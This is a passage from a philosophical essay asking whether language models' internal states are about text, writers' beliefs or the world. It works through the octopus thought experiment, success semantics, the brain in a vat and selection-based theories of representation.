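In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue more broadly that a model cannot learn meaning from text alone, because the training data contain only expressions. They take an expression's meaning to be its relation to what a speaker intends to communicate, and hold that such intentions concern things outside language, whether in the physical world or an imagined one.

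Bender and Koller's best-known argument is a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see either island, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies very accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It can manage small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but it gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to send in response to similar messages. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon from a few sticks, Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't help.

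In December 2019, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, an early language model, a version of A's last message, and it generated the reply, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chat systems give sensible advice when they get such requests, although developers train them on more than text prediction. The thought experiment is therefore a poor guide to how well a system trained on text can answer. Bender and Koller's point about meaning doesn't depend on the octopus giving a bad answer. Even if A accepts the reply about the catapult as meaningful, they say, A has supplied all of its meaning.

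Bender and Koller's point depends heavily on their definition of meaning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same criticism of the related argument that language models are "stochastic parrots", which it says works only if meaning depends on speakers' intentions and on reference to things outside the speaker. Success semantics also ties content to things outside the thinker, but it doesn't require an intention to communicate, which Ramsey's chicken doesn't have. As Williams notes, Bender and Koller were strictly asking whether models understand language, not what the models' internal states represent.

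Success semantics gives different results for the two halves of the octopus's story. While the octopus eavesdrops, its predictions succeed if B sends the messages it expects, so its states are about signals on the cable. This half resembles pretraining. After it cuts the cable, the octopus wants company, which A can provide only by surviving. Whether its advice gets it company now depends on the bear and the sticks. By Whyte's principle, the states behind the advice could then have truth conditions involving sticks, although the octopus has never seen one. Its states are therefore about signals in the first half because predicting signals is all it does then, not simply because it is limited to the cable.

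Bender and Koller's programming example shows that the boundary between text and meaning can also be hard to draw. They imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without any record of what the programs do, and say it would be unfair to expect the model to run one. Colleagues pointed out to them that real collections of code include tests, which list a program's inputs with the correct outputs. Bender and Koller reply that a learner could use these tests only if its developer had equipped it to recognise them, in which case it would have more than form to learn from. On the corpus-directed reading, the model doesn't need to be equipped in this way. If a file shows a program, an input and then the output, the output is the next piece of text, so a state that predicts it accurately is correct about both the text and what the program does.

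In *Talking about large language models* (2024, first version December 2022), Murray Shanahan starts from the word "belief" and compares three prompts. One asks for the first person to walk on the Moon, another asks where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring, and the third is "Twinkle, twinkle". For a human reader, the answers depend on the real world, a fictional world and the wording of a nursery rhyme. In all three cases, the underlying model estimates what words are likely to follow. The corpus-directed reading fits this description well because it gives all three predictions the same kind of truth condition.

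Shanahan also calls it a serious mistake to confuse knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" with knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He grants that one could perhaps argue that a model literally knows which words typically follow others. This is close to the corpus-directed reading, but he doesn't adopt that reading as a theory of what the model's states are about.

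Some readers took Shanahan to mean that a language model is merely a next-token predictor and so could never have beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he denies that he meant this. He is concerned with when it is appropriate to use the word "belief". He finds it reasonable to speak of the knowledge encoded in a model that only returns probabilities, but misleading to speak of its beliefs, because the model does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. In his view, the word fits most naturally where a person can check whether a pot is full of water and then act on what they find. He thinks it needs fewer caveats as a system gains images, tools or a body.

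This caution applies to the first step of the derivation, which replaced an action with a prediction. Ramsey's chicken acts and learns from the results, so Shanahan could accept the formula for the chicken and still refuse to say that a pretrained model believes anything. But we can still ask, without using the word "belief", what would make a pattern in the model's vectors correct or incorrect.

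### Which text?

The corpus-directed reading refers to what comes next in the text, but a model processes text both during and after training. "The text" could mean the training corpus, human writing in general or the document the model is now processing, and what counts as an error depends on which is meant.

The loss compares each prediction with a token in the training corpus, so a model's states could be about that corpus. An error would then be a mismatch with the corpus. Predicting a misprint in the corpus would be correct, and a model that had memorised the whole corpus would make no errors, however badly it predicted new text. Many states would also have no truth condition. When a frozen model processes a newspaper article from the year after its training, the corpus contains no next token for its prediction to match.

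We could instead treat the corpus as a sample of human writing. A prediction would then be wrong if it differed from the frequencies in human writing as a whole. Suppose "Warsaw" follows the phrase 94 per cent of the time in all such writing. In about one in ten samples of 1,000 occurrences of the phrase, "Warsaw" will follow at least 950 times. A model that learned a probability of 0.95 from such a sample would match its corpus but slightly overestimate the frequency in the wider body of writing, so memorising the corpus would no longer guarantee success.

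But a standard based on the wider source has to specify which period's writing counts. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* states a limit on how well any model could predict a language if the language were a stationary source, meaning one whose statistics stay the same over time, but human writing isn't stationary. Williams describes the feedback in pretraining as a comparison with the actual token in the training example, yet he judges the answer "Warsaw" by what people write after the capital has moved. In his example, people haven't yet changed what they write, so both standards give the same result. Once everyone writes "Kraków", a model that hasn't been retrained is still right about the writing of its training period but wrong about current writing.

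If the relevant text is the document in front of the model, the next token is a definite fact, like whether there are cookies in the cupboard. In an article announcing the move, "Kraków" may be the accurate prediction on the day it happens. A prediction is wrong if it doesn't match this article, whatever other people write. But a single document has only one next token, so a probability of 0.95 has no frequency to match. We can compute the prediction's loss, which is 0.05 or 3.51 depending on which city the document names, but to call 0.95 the right probability we have to compare the document with others like it.

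The answer depends on which documents count as similar. "Warsaw" might follow the phrase in 95 per cent of all texts but in only a few per cent of novels set in 1500, when Kraków was the royal seat. A language model uses the whole context, and a context of several hundred words will usually occur only once in a corpus, so there are no repeated cases to count. Whether a probability was right then depends on what writers would have put in circumstances like these, which is not strictly a fact about existing text. For long contexts, the corpus-directed reading therefore begins to depend on facts about writers, which are the subject of the source-directed reading.

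Shea's view of success suggests how to combine the three answers. The frog's habit survived because its ancestors caught particular flies, but its function is to catch food now, not those long-gone flies. Similarly, particular tokens in the corpus shaped the model's dispositions, but the dispositions were good at predicting text of a certain kind, so they can succeed or fail with a new document of that kind. On this view, a prediction has to match the next token in the current document, and writers' habits set the standard for its probabilities. A model that keeps predicting "Warsaw" after writers have switched to "Kraków" is failing, as a frog does when its pond now contains only pellets.

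### The brain in a vat

On the corpus-directed reading, a model is like a brain in a vat, whose sensations come from a computer. Suppose the brain wants the taste of cherries, seems to see a cherry and sends the command to eat it. If success means getting the taste, the attempt succeeds if and only if the program responds with the right signals. The state behind the attempt is therefore about the program, and it can be true even though there is no cherry. Likewise, in Williams's example, the state behind "Warsaw" can be correct even though Warsaw is no longer the capital.

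The philosopher Hilary Putnam considered what such a brain's word "tree" could refer to, if not to trees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat* lists his three suggestions: trees in the brain's stream of experience, the electrical impulses that cause the experience, and the features of the program that cause the impulses. Experience has no clear counterpart in a language model. The impulses correspond to tokens, which would support the corpus-directed reading. The features of the program correspond to whatever produces the tokens. During training, that could be the file that supplies them or the person who wrote the text in the file, so this suggestion could equally support the corpus-directed or the source-directed reading.

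A brain in a vat has some advantages over a pretrained model. Its commands change what the program sends next, so it can reach for an apparent cherry, squeeze it and try another. It also has many desires, which help to narrow down what its states are about. If scientists removed the brain from a body only yesterday, it learned its habits among real cherries. Under a theory that bases content on selection history, its states could then still be about cherries, though they would now be mostly false. A pretrained model has no such history, so in this respect it is like a brain that has always been in the vat.

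But a model's corpus is connected to the world in a way that the vat's program may not be. The program could run in a universe without cherries, whereas people wrote "Warsaw" so often partly because it is the capital of Poland. The comparison is closer if we connect the computer to cameras in an orchard, so that the brain seems to see a cherry when a real one is in view. If the cameras freeze and the program keeps supplying the taste, the brain's attempts to eat cherries will still succeed after someone has picked the tree bare. By the standard of taste alone, the brain's states are about the program even while the cameras are working. Writers connect a language model to the world as the cameras connect the brain to the orchard. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, predicting "Warsaw" would stay accurate until writers heard about the move.

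## Whether truth must guarantee success or only make it likelier

Whyte's principle says that a belief's truth condition guarantees success. A model that predicts "Warsaw" can be wrong even though Warsaw is the capital of Poland, because the writer may have used a different word, so the principle seems to imply that the state behind the prediction isn't about Poland's capital. People's true beliefs don't guarantee success either, since someone who rightly believes there are cookies in the cupboard may find it locked. Philosophers have tried to repair the principle to allow for such cases, and their repairs have different consequences for language models.

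### Obstacles nobody thought of

Sometimes Ana's true belief about the cookies won't help her because she is wrong about something else, such as which room the cupboard is in. Success semanticists handle such cases by comparing several actions that share one belief, using the simultaneous equations described earlier.

In 1994, the philosopher Robert Brandom raised a harder case, in which the person fails even though all her beliefs are true. If it has never occurred to Ana that someone might have locked the cupboard, she has no false belief about the lock, and she fails because she doesn't know it is locked.

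Whyte replied that anyone who acts also believes that nothing stands in the way. Ana would believe that if the cupboard is in the kitchen and the cookies are in it, opening it will get her the cookies. The lock makes this belief false, so her failure does come from a false belief.

Nanay objects that this extra belief either doesn't guarantee success or makes the theory trivial. Whyte argues that people have this belief, since they wouldn't act if they thought they would fail. But this shows only that they don't believe there is an obstacle, not that they believe there is none. People often try things that may well not work, so they need to believe at most that they have a chance, and they can be right about that and still fail. Whyte could instead define the extra belief as whatever would guarantee success when added to the person's other beliefs. True beliefs would then guarantee success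 by definition, whatever they were about. Brandom had made the same charge of triviality.

In *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated* (2004), Dokic and Engel defend the guarantee in another way. Lifting a glass puts someone in a position to know that it wasn't glued to the table, even if they never thought about it. Dokic and Engel call this implicit knowledge, and argue that when people act, they implicitly know that the possible obstacles are absent. González de Prado Salas points out that this works only when the action succeeds. Someone who pulls at a glued glass isn't in a position to know that it is free, and this is the case in which Whyte's principle requires a false belief.

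González de Prado Salas thinks the charge of triviality is too quick, because we could still learn what a belief is about by comparing the actions it leads to. His own objection is that the comparison may never isolate the belief's content. Suppose a cook believes the water in a pot is boiling. Rotten pasta would make her fail if she used the water to cook pasta, but not if she used it to set a thermometer to 100°C, so comparing the two actions shows that her belief isn't about the pasta. Similarly, a lot of salt in the water would spoil the thermometer reading but not the pasta. But very low air pressure would spoil both, since water then boils at a lower temperature, and so would someone knocking over the pot. Other actions might show that the belief isn't about these conditions either, but the cook is disposed to do only so many things with boiling water. If some obstacle would defeat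 all of them, the theory implies that her belief is partly about the absence of that obstacle.

### Making success more likely

On Nanay's version, a correct state only has to make the action more likely to succeed than an incorrect one would, rather than guarantee success. Someone reaching for an apple represents its position, size and weight. Getting these right makes them more likely to end up eating the apple, although it could still explode when touched.

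Nanay also limits the theory to the states that directly guide an action, which he calls pragmatic representations. His example is a person throwing a ball at a basket while wearing goggles that shift everything to the left. The person misses at first but succeeds after some practice. When they take off the goggles, they miss again until they readjust. Their beliefs about where the basket is don't change as they readjust, so Nanay concludes that something other than belief guides the throw. He prefers pragmatic representations because their correctness improves the chance of success regardless of what else is in the person's mind. By contrast, a true belief about cookies helps only if the person's other beliefs don't send them to the wrong room.

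These states therefore have rather thin contents. Nanay accepts that the state guiding a slap represents where the man's face is, but not who he is. In a language model, the last-layer vector from which the network computes token probabilities is the nearest thing to a pragmatic representation. The same vector could make "Warsaw" the best guess in an encyclopedia entry or in a pupil's answer to a quiz. By analogy, it would represent which token comes next but not why. If any states are about Poland, they are probably in earlier layers, where Nanay's theory doesn't apply.

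Shojaeenejad sees no need for the restriction. He considers how the whole set of beliefs behind an action raises the probability of success, then compares different sets to find out what each belief contributes. His version could cover states in any layer of a network, so it is more useful to someone who favours the world-directed reading.

González de Prado Salas objects that too many conditions make success more likely. When a frog in the northern hemisphere shoots its tongue at the spot where it represents a fly, it is more likely to catch the fly if the fly is in the northern hemisphere than if it isn't. So by Nanay's definition, the frog's state could represent that the fly is in the northern hemisphere. It could also represent that the fly is slightly to the right of that spot, because a gust of wind might carry the tongue there, and a fly that isn't there could be anywhere else in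 the universe.

Choosing the condition that raises the probability most doesn't avoid this, because the frog is even more likely to succeed if the fly is at the right spot, there is no wind, no leaf is in the way, and so on. A complete list of such conditions would guarantee success, which leads back to the version Nanay wanted to replace. Limiting the theory to normal circumstances doesn't help much, because we would need to define "normal" without referring to what the frog represents. If we could do that, González de Prado Salas argues, we could say that truth guarantees success in normal circumstances, and wouldn't need probabilities.

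### What guarantees an accurate prediction

None of these authors discusses next-token prediction, but their arguments can be applied to it. Once a model has made a prediction, no obstacle can intervene the way a lock can stop Ana. If the model's best guess is "Warsaw" and the next token is "Warsaw", the guess is right. Brandom's objection therefore doesn't affect the corpus-directed reading, which doesn't need an extra belief about obstacles. But the guarantee of success is trivial, because the guess being right is the same thing as the next token being "Warsaw".

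No fact about Poland gives the same guarantee, since writers make mistakes, tell jokes and invent things. We could follow Whyte and add the condition that nothing stops the writer from naming the actual capital. To get a state that is just about Poland, we would then have to separate the fact from that condition by comparing predictions, such as the earlier ones about where Poland's parliament meets and which region its capital is in. The comparison can exclude typing errors, because an error in one text needn't affect the others, but all the predictions depend on writers who know about Poland and write what they know.

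González de Prado Salas's argument is stronger here than in the boiling water example. The cook can do many things with the water, so an obstacle to all of them has to be rather far-fetched, such as the wizard's spell that González de Prado Salas suggests. For a text predictor, the remaining obstacle is an ordinary one, a writer who is misinformed or not being serious. At most, the comparison gives us the condition that Warsaw is the capital and that writers know this and say so. But the predictions would be equally accurate if writers only believed it, so the condition need only cover what writers believe and say.

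A model's output is a probability, which raises another problem. Dokic and Engel hold that Whyte's principle applies only to full beliefs. Someone who thinks there is an even chance of rain may stay at home to avoid the risk of a wet picnic, and will succeed whether or not it rains. That success therefore doesn't show what the half-belief is about. Dokic and Engel say we must identify a belief's content before we can assign the belief a degree, and that the content is what would be enough for success if the person held the belief fully.

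This suggests that when a model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.95, its state could be about this text's next token, rather than about how often "Warsaw" follows such contexts. The 0.95 would then be something like a degree of confidence. If the text continues with "Kraków", the state's content is false, but this doesn't show that 0.95 was the wrong degree of confidence.

### The fact and the writer's belief

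If truth only has to make success more likely, facts about Poland can qualify. Suppose that if Warsaw is the capital, the writer of a text believes that it is with probability 0.98. If it isn't, perhaps because the government has moved, the probability is 0.10. A writer with this belief continues "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" with probability 0.97, and a writer without it does so with probability 0.05. (These numbers are invented.) If Warsaw is the capital, the probability that the next token is "Warsaw" is

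0.98 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.05 ≈ 0.95,

and if it isn't, the probability is

0.10 × 0.97 + 0.90 × 0.05 ≈ 0.14.

A prediction of "Warsaw" is therefore almost seven times as likely to be right if Warsaw is the capital. That fact passes Nanay's test, although it failed Whyte's.

But the writer's belief and the next token itself also pass. The table compares all three conditions. Because log loss is a matter of degree, the table also gives the average loss of a model that assigns "Warsaw" a probability of 0.95, treating every other continuation as a single alternative.

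| Condition | Probability of "Warsaw" if it holds | Probability if it doesn't | Average loss if it holds | Average loss if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw is the capital | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 2.58 |
| The writer believes that Warsaw is the capital | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 2.85 |
| The next token is "Warsaw" | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

In this example, the fact affects the text only by affecting what the writer believes. In probability theory, this means the belief "screens off" the fact from the token. If the writer believes Warsaw is the capital, the probability of "Warsaw" is 0.97 whether or not the belief is true. If the writer doesn't believe it, the probability is 0.05 either way.

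Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, study the same pattern in theories that say a perceptual belief is about one of its causes. When someone sees a dog, the dog causes a pattern on the retina, and the pattern causes the belief that there is a dog. If the pattern screens off the dog, the belief is always more probable given the pattern than given the dog. Roche and Sober prove that a theory which chooses the cause that makes the belief most probable therefore can't make it a belief about the dog. Their subject is what causes a state rather than what makes it succeed, but the mathematics carries over to the writer's case. The difference that the fact makes to the probability of "Warsaw" is the product of two other differences:

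(0.98 − 0.10) × (0.97 − 0.05) = 0.88 × 0.92 ≈ 0.81.

The writer's belief that Warsaw is the capital makes a difference of 0.92 to the probability of success. The fact that Warsaw is the capital can make as large a difference only if writers always believe it when it is true and never when it is false. If a state is about whatever makes success most likely, then it is about the writer's belief rather than about Poland.

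But if we choose the condition that most raises the probability of success, the model's state isn't about the writer's belief either. What the writer intends to put next is closer to the text than what the writer believes about Poland, and the two differ when a novelist writes for an ignorant character. The next token itself is closer still, and raises the probability of success to 1. The rule therefore leads back to the corpus-directed reading, much as it led back to a guarantee in the frog's case.

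Facts can affect a text without going through the writer's beliefs. If a writer gets Poland's capital wrong and an editor checks the article against an atlas, the actual capital can still affect the printed word, but only through the editor's beliefs. An automatic weather station can publish a temperature without anyone having a belief about it. The instrument's reading then takes the place of the writer's belief and screens off the actual temperature from the published text.

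### What a rule for choosing would need

The world-directed reading needs a rule for selecting the fact as what the state is about, rather than the token, the writer's belief, or an earlier cause. The rule can't be to choose the most distant cause that makes the prediction more likely to succeed. The Polish royal court moved from Kraków to Warsaw around 1600, which made it more likely that Warsaw would be the capital today and that people would write that it is. Under that rule, the state would be about the court's move, or about something even earlier.

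Another idea is to ask instead which condition is most probable given that the prediction was accurate. The answer depends on the prior probability that Warsaw is the capital. If the prior was 0.5, an accurate prediction makes it 0.87 probable that Warsaw is the capital and 0.96 probable that the writer believes it is. If the prior was 0.999, those probabilities are 0.9999 and 0.9989, so the fact is more probable than the belief.

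But this rule favours vague conditions. For example, the capital is always at least as likely to be either Warsaw or Kraków as it is to be Warsaw. Roche and Sober examine eight basic theories that rely only on probabilities and causes, along with 240 combinations of them. Some avoid "either-or" contents and some identify a cause in the middle of a chain, but none does both. They don't conclude that every theory of this kind must fail.

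A better argument for the fact is that one state may help predict texts by many writers. Suppose that the initial probability that Warsaw is the capital is 0.5, and that two writers form their beliefs independently, with the probabilities given earlier. The second writer then has a 0.55 probability of writing "Warsaw". This rises to 0.88 if we learn that the first writer believes Warsaw is the capital, and to 0.95 if we also learn that the belief is true. The first writer's belief therefore doesn't screen off the fact from the second writer's text. A rule that selected one condition relevant to all the texts would select the fact over any particular writer's belief.

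A supporter of the source-directed reading could reply that the state is about whoever wrote the current text, just as "here" refers to wherever the speaker is. "The writer of this text believes that Warsaw is the capital" is also a single condition, and in each text it screens off the fact. The rule would select the fact only if there were a reason to exclude conditions of this kind.

We can test a rule for perceptual beliefs by checking whether it assigns the right content, because we already accept that people have beliefs about dogs and not just about their retinas. We have no agreed answer for a language model, so we can't justify a rule by the content it assigns. The rule would need other support, such as an explanation of why the model's predictions succeed. Explaining success is central to Simon Blackburn's version of success semantics.

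## Arguments that the content reaches beyond the text

In *Success Semantics* (2005), Blackburn begins with names rather than whole beliefs. He argues that a sign in a person's thinking refers to Warsaw because actions based on the sign, when they succeed, typically do so at least partly because of something about Warsaw. A traveller who wants to see the Polish parliament takes a train to Warsaw, and her trip succeeds partly because the parliament is there. Another traveller wants to see the Vistula, and his trip succeeds because the river runs through the city. The trips succeed because of different facts, but both are facts about Warsaw.

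A rail strike could ruin either trip without changing what the traveller was thinking about, because the account only concerns typical successes. Warsaw only has to be part of the explanation of those successes, not the condition that makes success most likely.

### Does Warsaw explain accurate predictions?

Blackburn was writing about people, so applying his account to a language model extends it. Suppose one state in a pretrained model helps predict many passages about Warsaw, including some about its parliament and some about the Vistula. These predictions are accurate partly because the parliament meets in the city, the river runs through it, and writers report such things. Comparing many predictions also rules out some of the more distant causes. The royal court's move from Kraków helps explain why people call Warsaw the capital, but not why they write that the Vistula runs through it.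 The city itself is part of every explanation, but so is people's habit of using the word "Warsaw". The argument therefore needs a reason to prefer the city to the word.

One possible reason to think the content reaches beyond the text is that a state formed by training on old writing also helps predict new articles by people who may have read none of that writing. If the old and new writers are describing the same city, the city explains why they agree.

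A barometer works in a similar way. Low air pressure moves the needle and also brings the storm, so the reading is a good sign of a storm even though neither causes the other. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) borrows this example from the philosopher Dennis Stampe to show that a representation needn't be an effect of what it represents. In the model's case, the city corresponds to the air pressure, the model's state to the reading, and the new article to the storm. But Goldstein and Levinstein say that the reading represents the storm. On a strict comparison, then, the model's state represents the new article, and the city only explains why the state is a good guide to it.

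Writers may agree because of the thing they describe, because they copy one another, or for both reasons. Many people would complete "Elementary, my dear" with "Watson" because they copy one another, although Sherlock Holmes never uses this exact phrase in Arthur Conan Doyle's stories. If several people measure the height of a river on the same day, their reports agree because of the river. The statement that Warsaw is the capital of Poland is somewhere in between, since most people who write it have read it somewhere. On Blackburn's account, different states in the same model could therefore have different kinds of content.

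Even when the city explains why people write as they do, training responds only to what they write. If the parliament moved and no text mentioned it, the traveller would arrive at an empty building, but the model's predictions would be as good as before, because their success depends on the parliament only as far as it affects the text.

A supporter of the world-directed reading can reply that an indirect cause still belongs to an explanation. This is true, so the city is part of the explanation. But so are the writers' beliefs, and Blackburn's account gives no reason to choose the city over them.

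If a model's state is about Warsaw only because Warsaw explains the success of the predictions based on it, then saying that the model predicts text so well because its states are about the world adds nothing to the explanation. It would be like saying that a pill makes people sleep because it has the power to cause sleep.

Content defined by success can still explain particular successes. Ana's actions over the years might determine that one of her beliefs is about cookies in the cupboard, and the cookies' being there today then explains why she gets one. A model's typical predictions might likewise determine that a state is about Poland's capital, and Warsaw's being the capital would then help explain one accurate prediction. But we would first have to establish from the typical predictions that the state was about the capital rather than the text, and the model's success can't establish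 this by itself.

### Selection for carrying information

Coelho Mollo and Millière look to a state's history to explain how it could be about something in the world. In the final version of their paper, published in February 2026, they set two conditions. The state must carry information about that thing through a suitable causal chain, and a selection process must have given it the function of carrying that information.

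A state can carry information about something without representing it. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but smoke can't misrepresent fire. Neurons in V1, an area of the brain that processes vision, carry information about edges in the scene, and evolution kept them because they did, so they have a function they can fail to perform. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that if the neurons fire when there is no edge, they misrepresent the scene.

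One argument that a language model can carry information about things it has never encountered relies on a comparison with people who learn from others. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because of what they have heard or read. The model would be a further link in the same chain of testimony.

Williams sees a difficulty for this kind of account. People often write about things that are absent, past, false or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that there is a coconut near the writer. This would be a serious problem if a model's state had to signal that a coconut was present, but it is less serious for lasting facts, such as where a city is, because these affect what people write wherever they are.

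The selection condition is harder for a pretrained model to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière's more confident argument relies on later training that rewards factual accuracy. In a 2026 summary of their paper, they argue "more tentatively" that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough. They find this most plausible in formally constrained domains, such as records of board games, where researchers have found states that track the position on the board. Training could keep such a state because tracking the position helps the model predict the next move.

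Chess shows why the constraint helps. If a file contains only legal games, the next move can put a knight on a square only if the position allows it. The players' opinions can't make an illegal move appear in the file, whereas a writer's mistaken belief about Poland can easily get into print. Similarly, in a file of correct sums, "85" follows "37 + 48 =" because 37 and 48 make 85, so a state that tracks the sum will predict the text.

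But anyone who knows the rules of chess can work out the position in a game from the moves already listed. Two people can play by letter, or in their heads, without a board. A state that tracks the position is therefore about more than the next token, but still about something that the earlier text determines. The earlier text does not determine the capital of Poland in this way. Even if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right about games, extending their conclusion from chess positions to cities requires a further argument.

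Shea's frog, which fails when it swallows a pellet instead of a fly, shows where the difficulty lies. We can test the model in the same way by separating the fact from the text:

| Case | What selection rewards |
|---|---|
| Small black thing, no fly | Nothing |
| "Warsaw" in the text, but Warsaw isn't the capital | Predicting "Warsaw" |
| Warsaw is the capital, but "Kraków" in the text | Predicting "Kraków" |

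So the text is like the fly, because it makes the behaviour succeed. Poland's actual capital is more like the pond where the flies breed. Without the pond there would be no flies to catch, but that doesn't make the frog's state about the pond.

Philosophers also disagree about what animals' states represent. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, Karen Neander holds that a perceptual state represents whatever it has the function of responding to. For a toad that hunts flies, this would be small, dark, moving objects. For a language model, the simplest equivalent would be the tokens in its context that produce the state. The state would then be about earlier rather than later text, but still not about Poland.

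Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion about CLIP, a system that learns to match images with captions. Cameras and people connect its training data to the world, but Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that the training gives CLIP's states the function of tracking anything beyond what the matching requires. The same doubt applies to a model that predicts newspaper articles, unless predicting them well requires it to track the facts.

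Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that the central problem is how a representation connects to things in the world, rather than to other representations, but argues that this problem remains unsolved. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) challenges the selection argument, arguing that current models have trouble meeting the selection condition. It concludes that states in pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics, or facts about which words appear together, and argues that later training redirects these states towards human beliefs.

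This challenge is persuasive when a model is asked for Poland's capital, because it can do well by repeating what people usually write. It is less persuasive when there is no usual continuation to repeat. The first 30 moves of a chess game may form a sequence nobody has played before, so a model that predicts the next move has to work it out. In such cases, selecting for accurate text may also select for tracking whatever determines the text.

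Coelho Mollo and Millière's account also implies that two identical networks can differ in content. They imagine an untrained network whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained one. The two would give the same output for any input, but nothing in the untrained network would be about anything, because no process had selected its states for a purpose. In another example, a network that has only been pretrained happens to have the same weights as one that has also learned from human preferences. The first network would have only whatever content it got from learning to predict text. On this view, we couldn't tell what a model's states are about from its weights alone.

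### Facts as an intermediate step

Both arguments apply to individual states, though the selection argument defines success by the whole model's loss. Williams separates the two levels more sharply, since he allows that a part of the model could track real geography as a step towards producing probable text. For example, if the context suggests a writer who knows little geography, the model might start from the actual capitals and then adjust its answer away from the truth.

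Suppose a model is predicting the answer of a pupil who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia. An early part of the network produces a state that corresponds to Canberra, the actual capital. A later part responds to signs of the pupil's ignorance and makes "Sydney" the most likely next token. If the pupil writes "Sydney", the prediction succeeds, although the answer is false. The early state could still be correct, because it played the same role as it does when the writer is well informed. It can't simply mean that the next token is "Canberra", because then it would be wrong whenever the model successfully predicts a mistake like this.

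Rats may use a comparable arrangement to find food. Each "place cell" in the brain's hippocampus is most active when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to be strongly connected. Williams describes some models of route planning in which the brain uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal. Although the rat's overall task is to get food, the cells represent places, because the route works only if their pattern of connections fits the layout of the rat's surroundings.

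A text predictor might benefit from a shared store of facts. Suppose there are 190 countries and 20 kinds of writer, and each kind of writer is wrong about ten capitals. Storing a complete list for each kind would take 20 × 190 = 3,800 entries, while storing one list of capitals plus the exceptions would take 190 + 20 × 10 = 390. A real network doesn't store lists like this, but it has a limited number of weights, so using the same information for many writers can leave more room for other things.

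The shared list needn't contain the actual capitals, though. Suppose 15 of the 20 kinds of writer think Australia's capital is Sydney. The model needs 15 exceptions for Australia if the list has Canberra, but only 5 if it has Sydney. The list that needs the fewest exceptions is the one that fits what most writers believe, including their common mistakes.

Tracking the facts has an advantage only when they affect more of the text than the sentence that names the capital. People who think Sydney is the capital may still mention that the federal parliament meets in Canberra, or give a Canberra address for an embassy. A state that represents Canberra as the seat of government helps to predict these passages, even if it needs correcting when one of these writers names the capital. Prediction therefore benefits to some extent from tracking where the government is, and not just the usual answer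 to a quiz question.

Williams warns that a model might still rely only on statistics about words. Its states for "turquoise" and "navy" could mirror the relations between the colours only because the use of the words mirrors them. The match with the colours would then be a side effect, just as a copy of a portrait resembles the sitter because the portrait does.

Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model relies on real geography or on word statistics. Researchers would change the model's internal states to fit geography more closely, and separately to fit the word statistics more closely. If the model relied on geography, the first change would improve its predictions more. The test needs cases in which geography and word statistics differ. Williams suggests that "Australia" may appear more often with "Sydney" than with the capital, "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with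 "Lagos" than with the capital, "Abuja". For a pretrained model, he says, an improvement has to mean more probable text, not more correct answers.

If geography explained more than simple textual statistics, it would be harder to argue that the world plays no part in the explanation. A supporter of the corpus-directed reading could respond by citing richer statistics, such as how city names occur with "parliament" and "embassy", and there is no obvious limit to this strategy. However, as the list of textual patterns grows, it looks more like a list of what people would write if Canberra were the capital. The fact that Canberra is the capital summarizes the list, which is a good reason to mention it when describing how the model works. But the list would be the same if everyone merely believed that Canberra was the capital.

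### What the training objective settles

Some critics of language models argue that the models don't represent the world because developers train them to predict words. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the same reasoning would wrongly imply that human thoughts are only about reproduction, since evolution favoured creatures that reproduced. They add that a model could represent the world as a means of predicting the next word.

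In *LLMs Are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024), Stephen Downes, Patrick Forber and Alex Grzankowski accept that developers build language models to predict tokens and train them on how well they do so. But they argue that describing a model as just a next-token predictor leaves out important explanations of what it can do. They compare this description to the "gene's-eye view" in biology, which explains evolution and development in terms of genes. Biologists who want to know how a wing works also need to study muscles and air.

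The goal of a whole can differ from the content of its parts. Suppose a newspaper survives by selling copies, and readers buy it because its weather desk makes accurate forecasts. The owners then keep the desk because it is right about the rain. The desk's charts are about rain, not sales, even though the owners judge the newspaper as a whole by whether it makes money.

But the example depends on why people buy the newspaper, so knowing that the newspaper has a goal of its own doesn't tell us whether its forecasts track the weather. If people buy it because they like cheerful forecasts, the owners will keep forecasters who promise sunshine, whether or not it rains. In pretraining, by contrast, accurate information about the world improves a model's predictions when writers use the same information, and makes them worse when writers don't.

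The comparison with evolution has the same gap. People who misjudged where a tiger was had fewer children, whatever anyone thought or wrote about it, so the tiger itself helped determine their success. But training doesn't penalize a model for being wrong about Poland if the text is wrong in the same way. Goldstein and Levinstein are therefore right that an objective doesn't settle what the parts represent, but this only removes an argument for the corpus-directed reading. To support the world-directed reading, one would have to show that some part tracks the world and that training kept it for that reason.

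What a model represents may also differ from what its internal states represent. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, treats a language model as philosophers of science treat scientific models, such as a set of equations that represents the climate. He concludes that the model represents a class of appropriate linguistic production, which its makers construct, and doesn't directly represent the world. This could be true of the whole model even if some of its internal states were about cities or rivers. Similarly, a model of the newspaper business would represent newspapers, even though the charts printed in them represent the weather.

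### The writer as the subject

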